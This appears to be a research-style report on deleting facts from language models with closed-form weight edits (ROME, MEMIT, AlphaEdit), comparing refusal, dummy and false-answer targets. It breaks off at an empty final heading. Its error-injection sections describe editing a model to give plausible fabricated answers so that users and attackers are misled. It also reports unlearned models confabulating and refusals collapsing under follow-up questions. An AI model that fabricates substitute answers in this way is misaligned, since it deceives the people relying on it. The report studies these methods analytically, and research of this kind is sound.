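# What to write in place of a fact deleted from a language model by a closed-form edit

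## How a closed-form edit stores a replacement for a fact

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It also learns facts from the huge body of text it is trained on. For example, a GPT model reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of what a model learns should not be there, such as a person's phone number or a step in making a weapon. The developer cannot delete such an item like a row in a database, because the model holds its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, with no separate entry for each fact. Retraining without the offending text is possible but very expensive. Knowledge editing is cheaper. The developer directly changes a small part of the weights to change the answer to one question without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour.

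ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are well-known closed-form editing methods, which means they compute the weight change from a formula that solves a least-squares problem. Their designers intended them for correcting facts. ROME takes a prompt and a new answer as input, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that the new answer is always false in CounterFact, a common test set for editing. In a correction, the new answer is already known, but a developer who wants to delete a fact must decide what the model should produce instead. This output is called the replacement target. It might be "I don't know", a meaningless string, a wrong answer, or a spread of probabilities in which no answer stands out. The effect of each choice depends on how the edit stores the target.

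Editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, gives the example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). The subject and relation make up the question, and the object is the answer. Triples have a direction, so ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate facts, and changing both takes two edits.

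### The MLP layer as a memory

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector of numbers called the hidden state. In each layer, attention adds information from other positions to this vector, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) adds the result of a computation on that position alone. The MLP multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vector between the two matrices is typically four times as wide as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-2 XL, an older model that much of this research uses, that vector has 6,400 numbers and the hidden state has 1,600.

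Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this arrangement as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The first matrix holds keys, each of which matches some pattern in the text so far, and the second holds one value per key, a vector that favours certain next tokens. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matched. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 training prefixes that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text that ends in a time range. But in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token agreed with the actual next word after the prefix that activated its key most at most about 3.5 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance (0.0004 per cent) but too low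 for the layer to be a simple lookup table. A typical input also activated hundreds of key-value pairs in a layer at once.

Closed-form editing uses a coarser version of the idea, which comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the ROME paper. They treat the whole middle vector as a single key, and the second matrix as a linear associative memory, a construction from the 1970s that stores pairs of vectors in one matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key returns, at least approximately, the value that belongs to it:

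W k ≈ v

Here W is the second matrix of the MLP, k is the key and v is the value. When the model processes "Space Needle", the last token of the name produces a particular k. Multiplying W by k gives v = Wk, which carries the information the model retrieves about the Space Needle, including its city, to later layers.

The evidence for focusing on that token and the middle layers comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They then restored clean internal states, a few at a time, to see which ones raised that probability again. At the last token of the subject, clean MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, and clean attention outputs only 1.6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*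 later reported surprising differences between the locations tracing identifies and those where edits work, so it is safer to treat the tracing result as a reason to try these layers than as evidence of where facts are stored.

### Finding the new value

An edit has two stages, and only the second is closed-form. The first uses gradient descent to find a single vector, adjusting it in small steps that each lower an error score. Every weight in the model stays frozen during this stage.

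ROME first needs the key. It runs the model on several short texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random beginning, and averages the middle vectors at the last token of the name. Then it looks for a new value, v*. It overwrites the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector z, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and adjusts z to lower a score with two parts:

score(z) = − average log P(target | prompt, with z in place) + KL divergence on "*subject* is a ..."

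The first part falls as the model gives the target more probability. The second part measures how far z has shifted the model's continuations of a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is a", so it penalizes edits that change what kind of thing the subject is. For example, after a rival method edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. ROME's search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

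MEMIT's search is much the same, except that it looks for a new hidden state at the last of several edited layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a limit of 25 search steps and a cap on the vector's movement of 0.75 times the length of the original hidden state for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 0.9 times for LLaMA. If a target needs a longer move than the cap allows, the search will fall short of it before the formula is applied.

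The target of this search doesn't have to be a sensible answer, or an answer at all, because the first part of the score can be anything that gradient descent can lower. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) kept the ROME and MEMIT machinery and swapped in six different objectives for deletion, some of which don't specify a new answer. But the search always produces a specific vector v*, even for an objective such as "make the old answer improbable", and the second stage writes that v* into the weights exactly as it would write the one for "Rome". In this sense a closed-form edit cannot leave a blank, since even a vector of zeros would be a value.

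### Computing the weight change

The second stage starts from the gap between the value the edit should store and the value the matrix returns now. This gap is the residual:

r = v* − Wk

The edit also needs a description of what it should leave unchanged. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are keys to preserve, and let C = K₀K₀ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected at ordinary tokens in Wikipedia articles. C records which directions in the space of keys are used heavily in everyday text.

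ROME then solves a constrained problem. Among all matrices that return exactly v* for the key k, it picks the one that disturbs the outputs for the preserved keys least, in total squared error. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the change ΔW must satisfy ΔW C = Λkᵀ for some vector Λ, so that ΔW = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The requirement ΔW k = r then fixes Λ, and the result is

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The denominator is a single number. In the numerator, the column r times the row kᵀC⁻¹ gives a matrix of rank one, which means every row is a multiple of the same row. The inverse of C gives more weight to directions that are distinctive of this subject and less to directions that are common in everyday text.

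MEMIT handles many facts at once. Stack their keys as the columns of a matrix K and their new values as the columns of V, and write R = V − WK for the residuals. MEMIT minimises the sum of two squared errors, one for missing the new values and one for disturbing the preserved keys:

‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖² + ‖ΔW K₀‖²

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In this formula, C is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample. The weight λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The first layer covers a sixth of the distance to the new hidden state, the next covers a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer covers the rest.

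*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) puts ROME and MEMIT into one notation and shows that they optimize the same objective under different constraints. ROME requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximate match and balances its accuracy against disturbance to the layer's other outputs.

The third method is the work of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*. They dropped the trade-off and restricted the edit to directions that the preserved keys do not use at all:

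ΔW = R KᵀP (KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and P is a projection onto the null space of the preserved keys, so P K₀ = 0. Any ΔW of this form returns zero for every preserved key and leaves the old outputs unchanged. When edits are made in sequence, another term similarly protects the keys of earlier edits. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because real models have hardly any directions that text never uses. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused when its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

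### Where the target enters

In all three formulas, v* appears only in the residual. Everything to the right of r or R comes from the subject's key and the statistics of ordinary text. If one developer uses ROME to overwrite the Eiffel Tower's location with "Rome" and another uses it to write "I don't know", their weight changes have different columns r but the same row kᵀC⁻¹/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The keys don't depend on what the edit writes, though for MEMIT this is strictly true only at the first edited layer. MEMIT recomputes the keys of later layers after each change, so those keys depend slightly on what the earlier layers now contain.

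The key also says little about which question the user asked. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, filled different prompt templates with the same subject in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found highly similar keys across all of them. A key stands for "Eiffel Tower", in other words, and hardly at all for "where is the Eiffel Tower". One consequence is that v* has to serve for every question about the subject. If the new value gets the location right and garbles the rest, the model's answers about the tower's height or architect will suffer too. (Another consequence, which Sun and colleagues exploit, is that the weight change gives away which subjects somebody edited.)

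Other subjects feel the edit as well. Let k' be the key of a different subject, one the developer never meant to touch. Before the edit the matrix returns Wk' for it. Afterwards it returns Wk' plus ΔW k', and putting ROME's formula in place of ΔW gives the spill:

ΔW k' = r · (kᵀC⁻¹k') / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The neighbour receives the same residual as the edited subject, scaled by a number that depends on the two keys. This number, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied in *Knowledge in Superposition*, is the dot product of the keys after "whitening", divided by the squared length of the edited key. Whitening rescales the space so that ordinary text spreads equally in every direction. The number is zero only when the two whitened keys are at right angles, and a model that stores more facts than it has dimensions cannot keep all their keys at right angles. In every model family that Hu and colleagues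 measured, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, the numbers clustered near zero with heavy tails on both sides. Larger models came closer to having every number at zero.

Most pairs of subjects therefore hardly interact, but a minority interact strongly. Meng and colleagues expected that minority to include subjects that share a relation and an answer, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, which are both located in Paris. They thought the model's representations of such subjects lie close together and that an edit to one is more likely to affect the others, so they collected such subjects for each fact in CounterFact.

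The scaling number does not depend on v*, so the choice of replacement target doesn't affect which neighbours the edit reaches or what fraction of the residual reaches them. The choice does set the residual's direction and length, which determine what is added to the neighbours and how much. A target whose value is close to the old one gives a short residual and little spill, but it also leaves the edited subject nearly unchanged.

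### A two-dimensional example

In a small example, keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The first axis stands for the old answer and the second for the replacement. The edited subject has the key k = (1, 0), so the matrix returns (1, 0), which is entirely the old answer. A neighbour has the key k' = (0.8, 0.6), so the matrix returns (0.8, 0.6), which still favours the old answer.

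The first case is a full replacement, v* = (0, 1). The residual is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Since C is the identity, kᵀC⁻¹k = 1 and kᵀC⁻¹k' = 0.8. ROME's edit sends k to (0, 1), as required. It also adds 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (−0.8, 0.8) to the neighbour's value, which changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). This completely removes the neighbour's old answer, although nobody asked for that.

A milder target is the halfway value v* = (0.5, 0.5), which favours neither answer. The residual shrinks to (−0.5, 0.5), the spill shrinks to (−0.4, 0.4), and the neighbour ends at (0.4, 1.0). The neighbour keeps half of its old component but still flips, because the replacement now outweighs the old answer there, while the two are equal at k. The flip is partly due to the set-up, in which the neighbour already had a component along the replacement axis. Halving the residual always halves the spill, regardless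 of the set-up.

MEMIT gives a different result on the first case. For a single fact its formula reduces to

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator. If s = kᵀC⁻¹k, MEMIT writes a share s/(1 + s) of the residual at k. In the example, s = 1, so the edit that aimed at (0, 1) leaves k at (0.5, 0.5), with half of the old value still in place. The neighbour goes to (0.4, 1.0). The changed matrix is identical to the one ROME produced for the halfway value, so a soft edit towards a strong target can be the same as an exact edit towards a weaker one.

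If k' is the only key to preserve, AlphaEdit leaves the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) but writes only part of the replacement at k, because it can use only the part of k at right angles to k'. The share written is 0.36/1.36, or about 26 per cent, so k ends near (0.74, 0.26), which is still mostly the old answer.

This two-dimensional example is simplified. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, real answers do not lie on axes, and many further layers turn a value into words. Two dimensions leave little room for keys to differ, while 6,400 leave far more, so the factor of 0.8 represents two closely related keys rather than a typical pair.

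MEMIT's edits also fall short of their target in real models, though by how much is harder to say. Averaged over the tokens used to estimate C, s equals the number of dimensions of the key divided by λ. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, so with λ = 15,000 an average key has an s of about 1.1, and one layer writes a little over half of the change assigned to it. Later layers work on the remaining distance, and by the same rough arithmetic six layers together cover about four fifths of it. But subject names are not average tokens, and s for their keys could be well above or below 1.1.

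Measured results suggest that replacement seldom suffers much. When Gupta and colleagues edited one fact at a time in a single layer, ROME and MEMIT performed almost identically on GPT-J. On Llama-2 7B, the new answer's average lead over the old one on reworded prompts was 69 points with ROME and 58 with MEMIT. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), which made edits one after another, likewise found that MEMIT's success rate stayed below the 100 per cent that ROME maintained until the model broke down. Such gaps are tolerable when correcting a fact, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. They matter more for deletion, because anyone allowed a second guess can still recover an old answer that ranks second.

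### The targets and how to compare them

Researchers have used five main kinds of target. Patil and colleagues study most of them as objectives, and each defines a different score for the search that finds v*.

- A refusal target declares ignorance. The search raises the probability of "I don't know", or of a sentence that fits the particular question.
- A dummy target has no meaning in context. Patil and colleagues used the word "dummy". Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, describe a variant in which "The mother tongue of David is" leads straight to the token that marks the end of a text.
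- A false-answer target is a wrong object of the right kind, such as Rome for Paris. This is the use for which ROME came with a ready-made test set.
- Fact erasure names no new answer. The search lowers the probability of the old one and accepts whatever comes up in its place. A stricter relative, the head projection objective, pushes the old answer out of the top few candidates at several layers as well as in the final output.
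- A maximum-entropy target spreads probability as evenly as possible over the whole vocabulary. Patil and colleagues apply it at a range of layers, using the "logit lens", a technique that reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the model's final output.

These choices differ on four questions. The first is whether someone with access to the model can still recover the deleted answer, either from what the edit left in the value or from layers it didn't change. The second is how the model responds when a user asks about the fact, which depends on v* and on how well the rest of the network handles a vector that never occurred in training. The third is whether an outsider can detect the deletion from the model's answers or weights. The fourth is how the edit affects neighbouring facts and the model as a whole. The spill formula predicts that these effects will depend on the length and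 direction of the residual.

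## The case for writing a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that deletion is a special case of editing. After a successful deletion, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on the fact. Developers train most chat models to respond "I don't know" when asked about facts missing from their training data, so a refusal of this kind is the natural replacement for a deleted fact. Li and colleagues call this refusal the "empty set" and write it as ∅. In their example, a model answers "Joe Biden" when a user asks for the president of the USA. A correction replaces the name with another name, and a deletion uses the same algorithm to replace it with an apology for not knowing.

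Honesty is a second argument for refusals. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had lost its knowledge of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks, and made up a description of the drug when asked about it. Gu and colleagues call an answer about forgotten material dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the material, fabricates a substitute, or abandons an earlier refusal when the user asks again. A false-answer target is designed to make the model give a fabricated substitute, so the resulting answers are dishonest by this definition. Gu and colleagues also argue that made-up substitutes mislead users more than open uncertainty does.

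### The definition and its premise

Let f be the original model, f′ the changed one, x a question and y its true answer. Li and colleagues compare three requirements for questions inside the scope of the change:

- Editing: f′(x) = y*, where y* is the new answer
- Unlearning: f′(x) ≠ y
- Editing as unlearning: f′(x) = ∅

In all three cases, f′(x) = f(x) for every other question.

The unlearning requirement rules out only the true answer, so a dummy word or a false answer satisfies it as well as a refusal does. The reason to prefer a refusal is that a model that never saw the fact would presumably refuse too, and researchers can test whether it does.

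In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how a model responds when asked about a fact it never learned. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts between invented companies, leaving out the part to be forgotten. When they asked this model for the effective date of a contract it had never seen, it gave a wrong answer, "05-09-2002", instead of refusing. Fine-tuning on many contract questions that all have definite answers probably teaches a model to give a definite answer every time. Shen and colleagues also observed that pretrained models are often much better than fine-tuned ones at admitting ignorance of fictitious things. The premise that a model would refuse if it had never learned the fact is therefore safer for facts from pretraining. For fine-tuned facts, the developer would like a refusal, but a model that never learned the fact would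 not necessarily give one.

Li and colleagues' definition also concerns only the model's outputs, so an edit can meet it through what *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls "behavioral suppression", in which the model merely stops expressing the knowledge. The paper distinguishes this from true forgetting, which requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without the data.

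### Tailored refusals and merged questions

Li and colleagues add two techniques, the first of which lets the model write its own refusals. They found that stock "I don't know" sentences, assigned at random, led to less trustworthy answers that often ignored what the user had asked about. So before the edit, they give the model an instruction, three worked examples and one question to forget. One example answers a question about the author of Harry Potter with "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." The model writes a similar sentence for the new question, and the edit uses that sentence as its target.

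Results from models that reason at length before they answer give some support for tailoring refusals. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared ways of training such models to refuse. Refusals that followed a coherent line of reasoning towards uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, against 0.48 for flat refusals.

The second technique, query merging, addresses the damage that ROME and MEMIT do when they make many edits. It joins several questions into one prompt and gives the whole prompt a single refusal as its target, so eighty questions in groups of five need 16 edits. This works because "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to every question in a group. Factual corrections can't be merged this way, because five questions usually have five different answers. Merging would also work with a dummy word, but not with false answers that have to suit each question. It conflicts with the first technique, because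 a refusal that names one question's subject doesn't fit the other four.

### How well the edits forget and retain

The main test used the chat version of Llama2-7B and 217 questions about real-world facts. Li and colleagues chose 40 for the model to forget and used the rest to measure what it retained. Their main score, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. The unedited model scored 0.82. They had GPT-4 rephrase the 40 questions to see whether forgetting carried over to new wordings.

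| Method | How it works | Forgotten | Forgotten, rephrased | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | closed-form | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| ROME | closed-form | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | closed-form | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| WISE | side memory | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | codebook | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference | training | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | training | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

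AlphaEdit best balances forgetting the chosen facts with keeping the rest. ROME and MEMIT score near zero on the forgotten questions only because they damage the model so badly that it can hardly answer anything. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forgotten questions while keeping its performance on the others. DPO trains the model on preferred answers, in this case "I don't know", so it has the same kind of target as the edits. It made the model forget less than AlphaEdit did, and performance on the other questions fell more.

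WISE and GRACE are knowledge editors, but not closed-form ones. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) explains that GRACE adds a codebook and WISE a side memory, and that each checks during generation whether a stored edit applies. Li and colleagues name WISE and AlphaEdit as the strongest editors, but only AlphaEdit's results are relevant to what happens when a closed-form edit writes a refusal into shared weights.

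Those results depend heavily on the model. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit scored 0.26 on forgotten questions and 0.66 on retained ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.52 and 0.85, so about half of the words in the answers it was meant to delete still appeared.

It did much worse on fine-tuned knowledge. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the PISTOL contracts and used AlphaEdit to delete 20 of the answers, the forgotten score was 0.05 but the retained score fell from 1.0 to 0.25. With 40 deletions the retained score was 0.01, while the score on real-world facts was still 0.73. The edit had wiped out the contracts as a group and left most other knowledge alone. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation is also possible. AlphaEdit protects keys sampled from general text, and invented company names don't occur there.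 (A concurrent project, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), tested ROME on fine-tuned facts only.)

Tailored refusals had mixed effects. In a run with 20 forgotten facts, they cut AlphaEdit's score on rephrased questions from 0.21 to 0.10, but also lowered its score on retained questions from 0.74 to 0.70. Human raters found the tailored refusals more relevant to the question. With MEMIT, they made the collapse worse, lowering the score on retained questions from 0.21 to 0.05.

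Merging helped ROME and MEMIT far more. With 80 facts to forget on Llama2-7B, the scores were:

| Questions per edit | Edits | ROME forgotten | ROME retained | MEMIT forgotten | MEMIT retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
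| 10 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Li and colleagues combine the two scores as (1 − forgotten) + retained. A perfect deletion scores 2, and a model that has collapsed or forgotten nothing scores about 1. With merging in groups of five, they report 1.622 for ROME and 1.632 for MEMIT, compared with 1.636 for AlphaEdit without merging and 1.596 for gradient difference. (Their detailed results give MEMIT 1.646 for groups of five; 1.632 is its score for groups of four.) These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, but merging clearly stopped ROME and MEMIT from destroying the model.

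Merging improves retention only partly because it requires fewer edits. ROME retained 0.27 and MEMIT 0.21 after 20 unmerged edits, compared with 0.42 and 0.71 after 20 merged edits, which covered four times as many facts. Perhaps a merged prompt produces a weaker edit for each question, which would also explain why forgetting mostly fails in groups of ten. The formulas don't show why forgetting works as well as it does in groups of five, because a closed-form edit writes to the key of one subject and a merged prompt can contain five subjects.

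### A refusal is a sentence

ROME was designed for short answers such as "Seattle". A refusal has several tokens, and a tailored one may have a dozen or more, but the single vector v* has to trigger the whole sentence. *HoReN* (2026) lists a separate editor, UnKE, for targets several sentences long. The closed-form deletion method in *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by writing a single end-of-text token.

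For a short stock refusal, the problem may be smaller than it looks. The search for v* raises the log probability of the target, which is a sum over its tokens:

log P("I don't know") = log P("I") + log P("don't" | "I") + log P("know" | "I don't")

Once a chat model has begun with "I don't", it is already likely to continue with "know", so the edit mainly has to produce the opening. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose refusals nearly always open with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. It similarly found that the internal direction that predicted a refusal represented the words of that opening rather than any general self-knowledge.

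But if a refusal is mostly its opening words, it may be fragile. Gu and colleagues took a model that had already lost hazardous biology knowledge and trained it to answer "I don't know". It refused 63 per cent of questions on the topic when first asked, but after a simple follow-up it still refused only 26 per cent of all the questions. They concluded that such training links certain trigger patterns to a phrase. They did not test closed-form edits, but an edit that raises the probability of the same phrase could have the same weakness.

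### Writing a refusal state instead of a sentence

Some researchers therefore target the internal state that precedes a refusal, so they don't have to search for a vector that produces particular words. Shen and colleagues' method, LUNAR, runs the model on reference prompts that the model already refuses, either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a made-up name. It subtracts the average MLP output on the forgotten prompts from the average on the reference prompts. The difference, r, points from "about to answer" to "about to refuse". LUNAR then changes the second MLP matrix to add r to the MLP output at every token of a forgotten prompt. Shen and colleagues choose the layer where the resulting refusals sound most like a lack of information and least like an objection to a harmful request.

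LUNAR is close to the methods in this report, because its objective has a closed-form solution. Let the columns of K be the keys of the forgotten tokens and those of K₀ the keys of the retained ones. Apart from a regularising term, the solution is

ΔW = r (k₁ + k₂ + ... + kₙ)ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with the same residual for every key. The change has rank one no matter how many facts it deletes. In practice, Shen and colleagues use gradient descent, because inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation.

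The scores below measure distance from a perfect result, where 0 means the model forgot everything it should and retained everything else. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the best rival method scored 22.8. Li and colleagues' figures for AlphaEdit with 20 deletions work out to about 75 on the same measure. The two experiments may not have deleted the same questions, and LUNAR had an advantage because it used the retained contracts as examples of what to preserve.

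Gu and colleagues' related method, ReVa, takes a refusal direction from 20 prompts that the model refused and trains the hidden states of forgotten material towards it. After ReVa training, the model refused 61 per cent of questions in the first round and 45 per cent in both rounds, compared with 26 per cent in both rounds after "I don't know" training from the same starting model.

### Refusals that spread

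A shared refusal may also reach questions that nobody wanted to delete. When MEMIT edits n facts, the value of a neighbour with key k′ changes by a weighted sum of their residuals:

ΔW k′ = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + ... + aₙrₙ

The weights aᵢ depend on how similar the keys are. Suppose a neighbour slightly resembles all of 40 deleted subjects, so that every weight is 0.02. If the new values are 40 unrelated answers of equal length, they point in different directions and mostly cancel, so their combined contribution is about 0.02 × √40, or 13 per cent of the length of one value. If all 40 are the same refusal, the contribution is 0.02 × 40, or 80 per cent. In practice it is usually smaller, because the search finds a different vector for each fact and most subjects have weights of both signs, which partly cancel. Neighbours that resemble the whole deleted group are still at risk, and the same arithmetic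 applies to any shared target, including a dummy word.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training a model to refuse forgotten questions can also make it more likely to refuse retained questions that resemble them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) measured this effect in a model trained to answer "No idea". Of 4,000 answers to neighbouring questions, 4.2 per cent were refusals or fragments of refusals. The rate was 0.5 per cent for questions about space missions and 9.0 per cent for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. The training included examples meant to preserve the answers to these neighbouring questions, so a method without such examples could do worse.

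One possible remedy is to vary the wording of the refusals. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws its targets from a pool of 100 refusals so that the model doesn't overfit to a single pattern, whereas query merging does the opposite. Varied wording may not help much if all refusals depend on the same parts of the network, and there is some evidence that they do. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits weights to make models refuse harmful requests, found substantial overlap between the parts behind refusals in five categories of harm.

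### Models that do not refuse

GPT-2 XL, the model ROME was originally tested on, has no chat training. It continues text, and "I don't know" is a strange continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". An edit can still make the model produce those words, but we can no longer argue that they are its natural response to a missing fact. Li and colleagues limit their claim to instruction-tuned models. Shen and colleagues likewise list LUNAR's dependence on an existing ability to refuse as a limitation, since a model without that ability has no refusal state to copy.

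A developer can also produce the refusal outside the edit. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the model so that it no longer strongly prefers any answer to a forgotten question. At inference, they compute a score from the model's raw outputs for every next token and trigger a refusal if the score indicates that the knowledge is missing. Because the refusal then doesn't have to erase anything, the edit can use a different target.

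## The case for writing a meaningless string or a false answer

A meaningless string or a false answer works as a target on any model, because the search for v* can raise the probability of any string, whereas a refusal target requires a model that can already refuse. With either of the first two targets, the model gives a definite output that neither reveals the fact nor indicates that the model doesn't know it.

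### Dummy targets

Patil and colleagues treat "dummy" and "I don't know" as two versions of one objective, the "empty response". The search maximises the probability of a fixed string d after the prompt x:

maximise p(d | x)

The main experiments used "dummy" because attackers recovered fewer deleted answers with it than with "I don't know". This may be because an unedited model almost never outputs "dummy", so the search has to move the value further from where it started.

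The other common dummy is the end-of-text token, which separates documents in the training data and makes the software around the model stop generating. In Wang and colleagues' example, the sentence about David's mother tongue stops before "French". They see this as the simplest way to use an editor for deletion, and their own method starts from such an edit.

Both dummies are only a token or two long, so v* doesn't have to trigger a whole sentence. They are also the same for every fact, so the developer doesn't need to supply a replacement for each one. Neither dummy misleads anyone, because nobody will believe "The mother tongue of David is dummy", though it is strictly false, and a sentence that stops at "is" isn't a claim.

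Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to overwrite facts from CounterFact and zsRE, a question-answering set, with the end-of-text token. They counted a fact as still known if the true answer appeared in the next ten tokens. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on three general tests.

| Model | Test set | Facts known before | Still known after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
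| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 1,212 | 4.6% | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 3,680 | 19.3% | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 5,702 | 20.6% | 0.656 | 0.650 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same shortened sentences left far more of the zsRE facts in place, 42 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 62 per cent in GPT-J. On CounterFact it did about as well as MEMIT with GPT-2 XL and worse with GPT-J.

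Wang and colleagues nevertheless object to the end-of-text target. They argue that a model has finite capacity and that every such edit adds a new association, which may disturb the model's other abilities. Their results give this argument little support when a few thousand facts are deleted. The reasoning scores hardly changed. On 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia facts, GPT-2 XL scored 0.085 before any deletion, 0.091 after MEMIT deleted the zsRE facts and 0.071 after it deleted the CounterFact ones. With their own method, which uses no replacement, the model scored 0.085 after the zsRE deletions and 0.076 after the CounterFact ones.

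*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* compared "dummy" with two other targets on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The other targets were an incorrect answer and an "avoidant" reply that professes ignorance of the author's books and then mentions *Pride and Prejudice*. A statistical test checked whether the edited model favoured right answers over wrong ones as strongly as a model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. With ROME, only "dummy" passed (p = 0.12, above the 0.05 threshold), while the other two targets left the model unable to answer many questions. However, those targets were full sentences and "dummy" is one word, so the difference may reflect length more than meaning. Even the "dummy" edits destroyed most of the model's general usefulness.

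Dummy targets are worst for ordinary users. Someone who asks about David's mother tongue gets a stray word or an empty reply, and can't tell it from a software fault. They will naturally rephrase the question, which is one of the ways Patil and colleagues recovered deleted answers. A developer who runs the model as a service could reduce the problem by detecting the fixed string and showing a proper message instead, but people who download the weights would still see the raw output.

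### Error injection

Patil and colleagues call writing a false answer "error injection". The objective is the same as for a dummy, with a false object y* in place of d. They took y* from the false objects in CounterFact, so ROME needs no adaptation. Outside such test sets, a false answer takes more work than a dummy, because somebody has to choose a plausible wrong answer for each fact and check that it is wrong.

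A plausible false answer gives a fluent reply that doesn't look like a deletion. An attacker may believe it and stop looking, whereas one who gets "dummy" knows that something is missing and keeps looking.

A false answer can also be closer to real ignorance than a refusal is. When Shen and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model about a contract it had never seen, it gave a wrong date instead of refusing. The TOFU experiments also support this. IKE, an editor that puts the new answers in the prompt without changing the weights, passed the resemblance test with incorrect answers (p = 0.25) but failed with "dummy" and with avoidant replies (p < 10⁻¹⁶ for both). Both results come from models that had learned invented facts in fine-tuning, so they may not hold for facts from pretraining.

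### How much the target itself gives away

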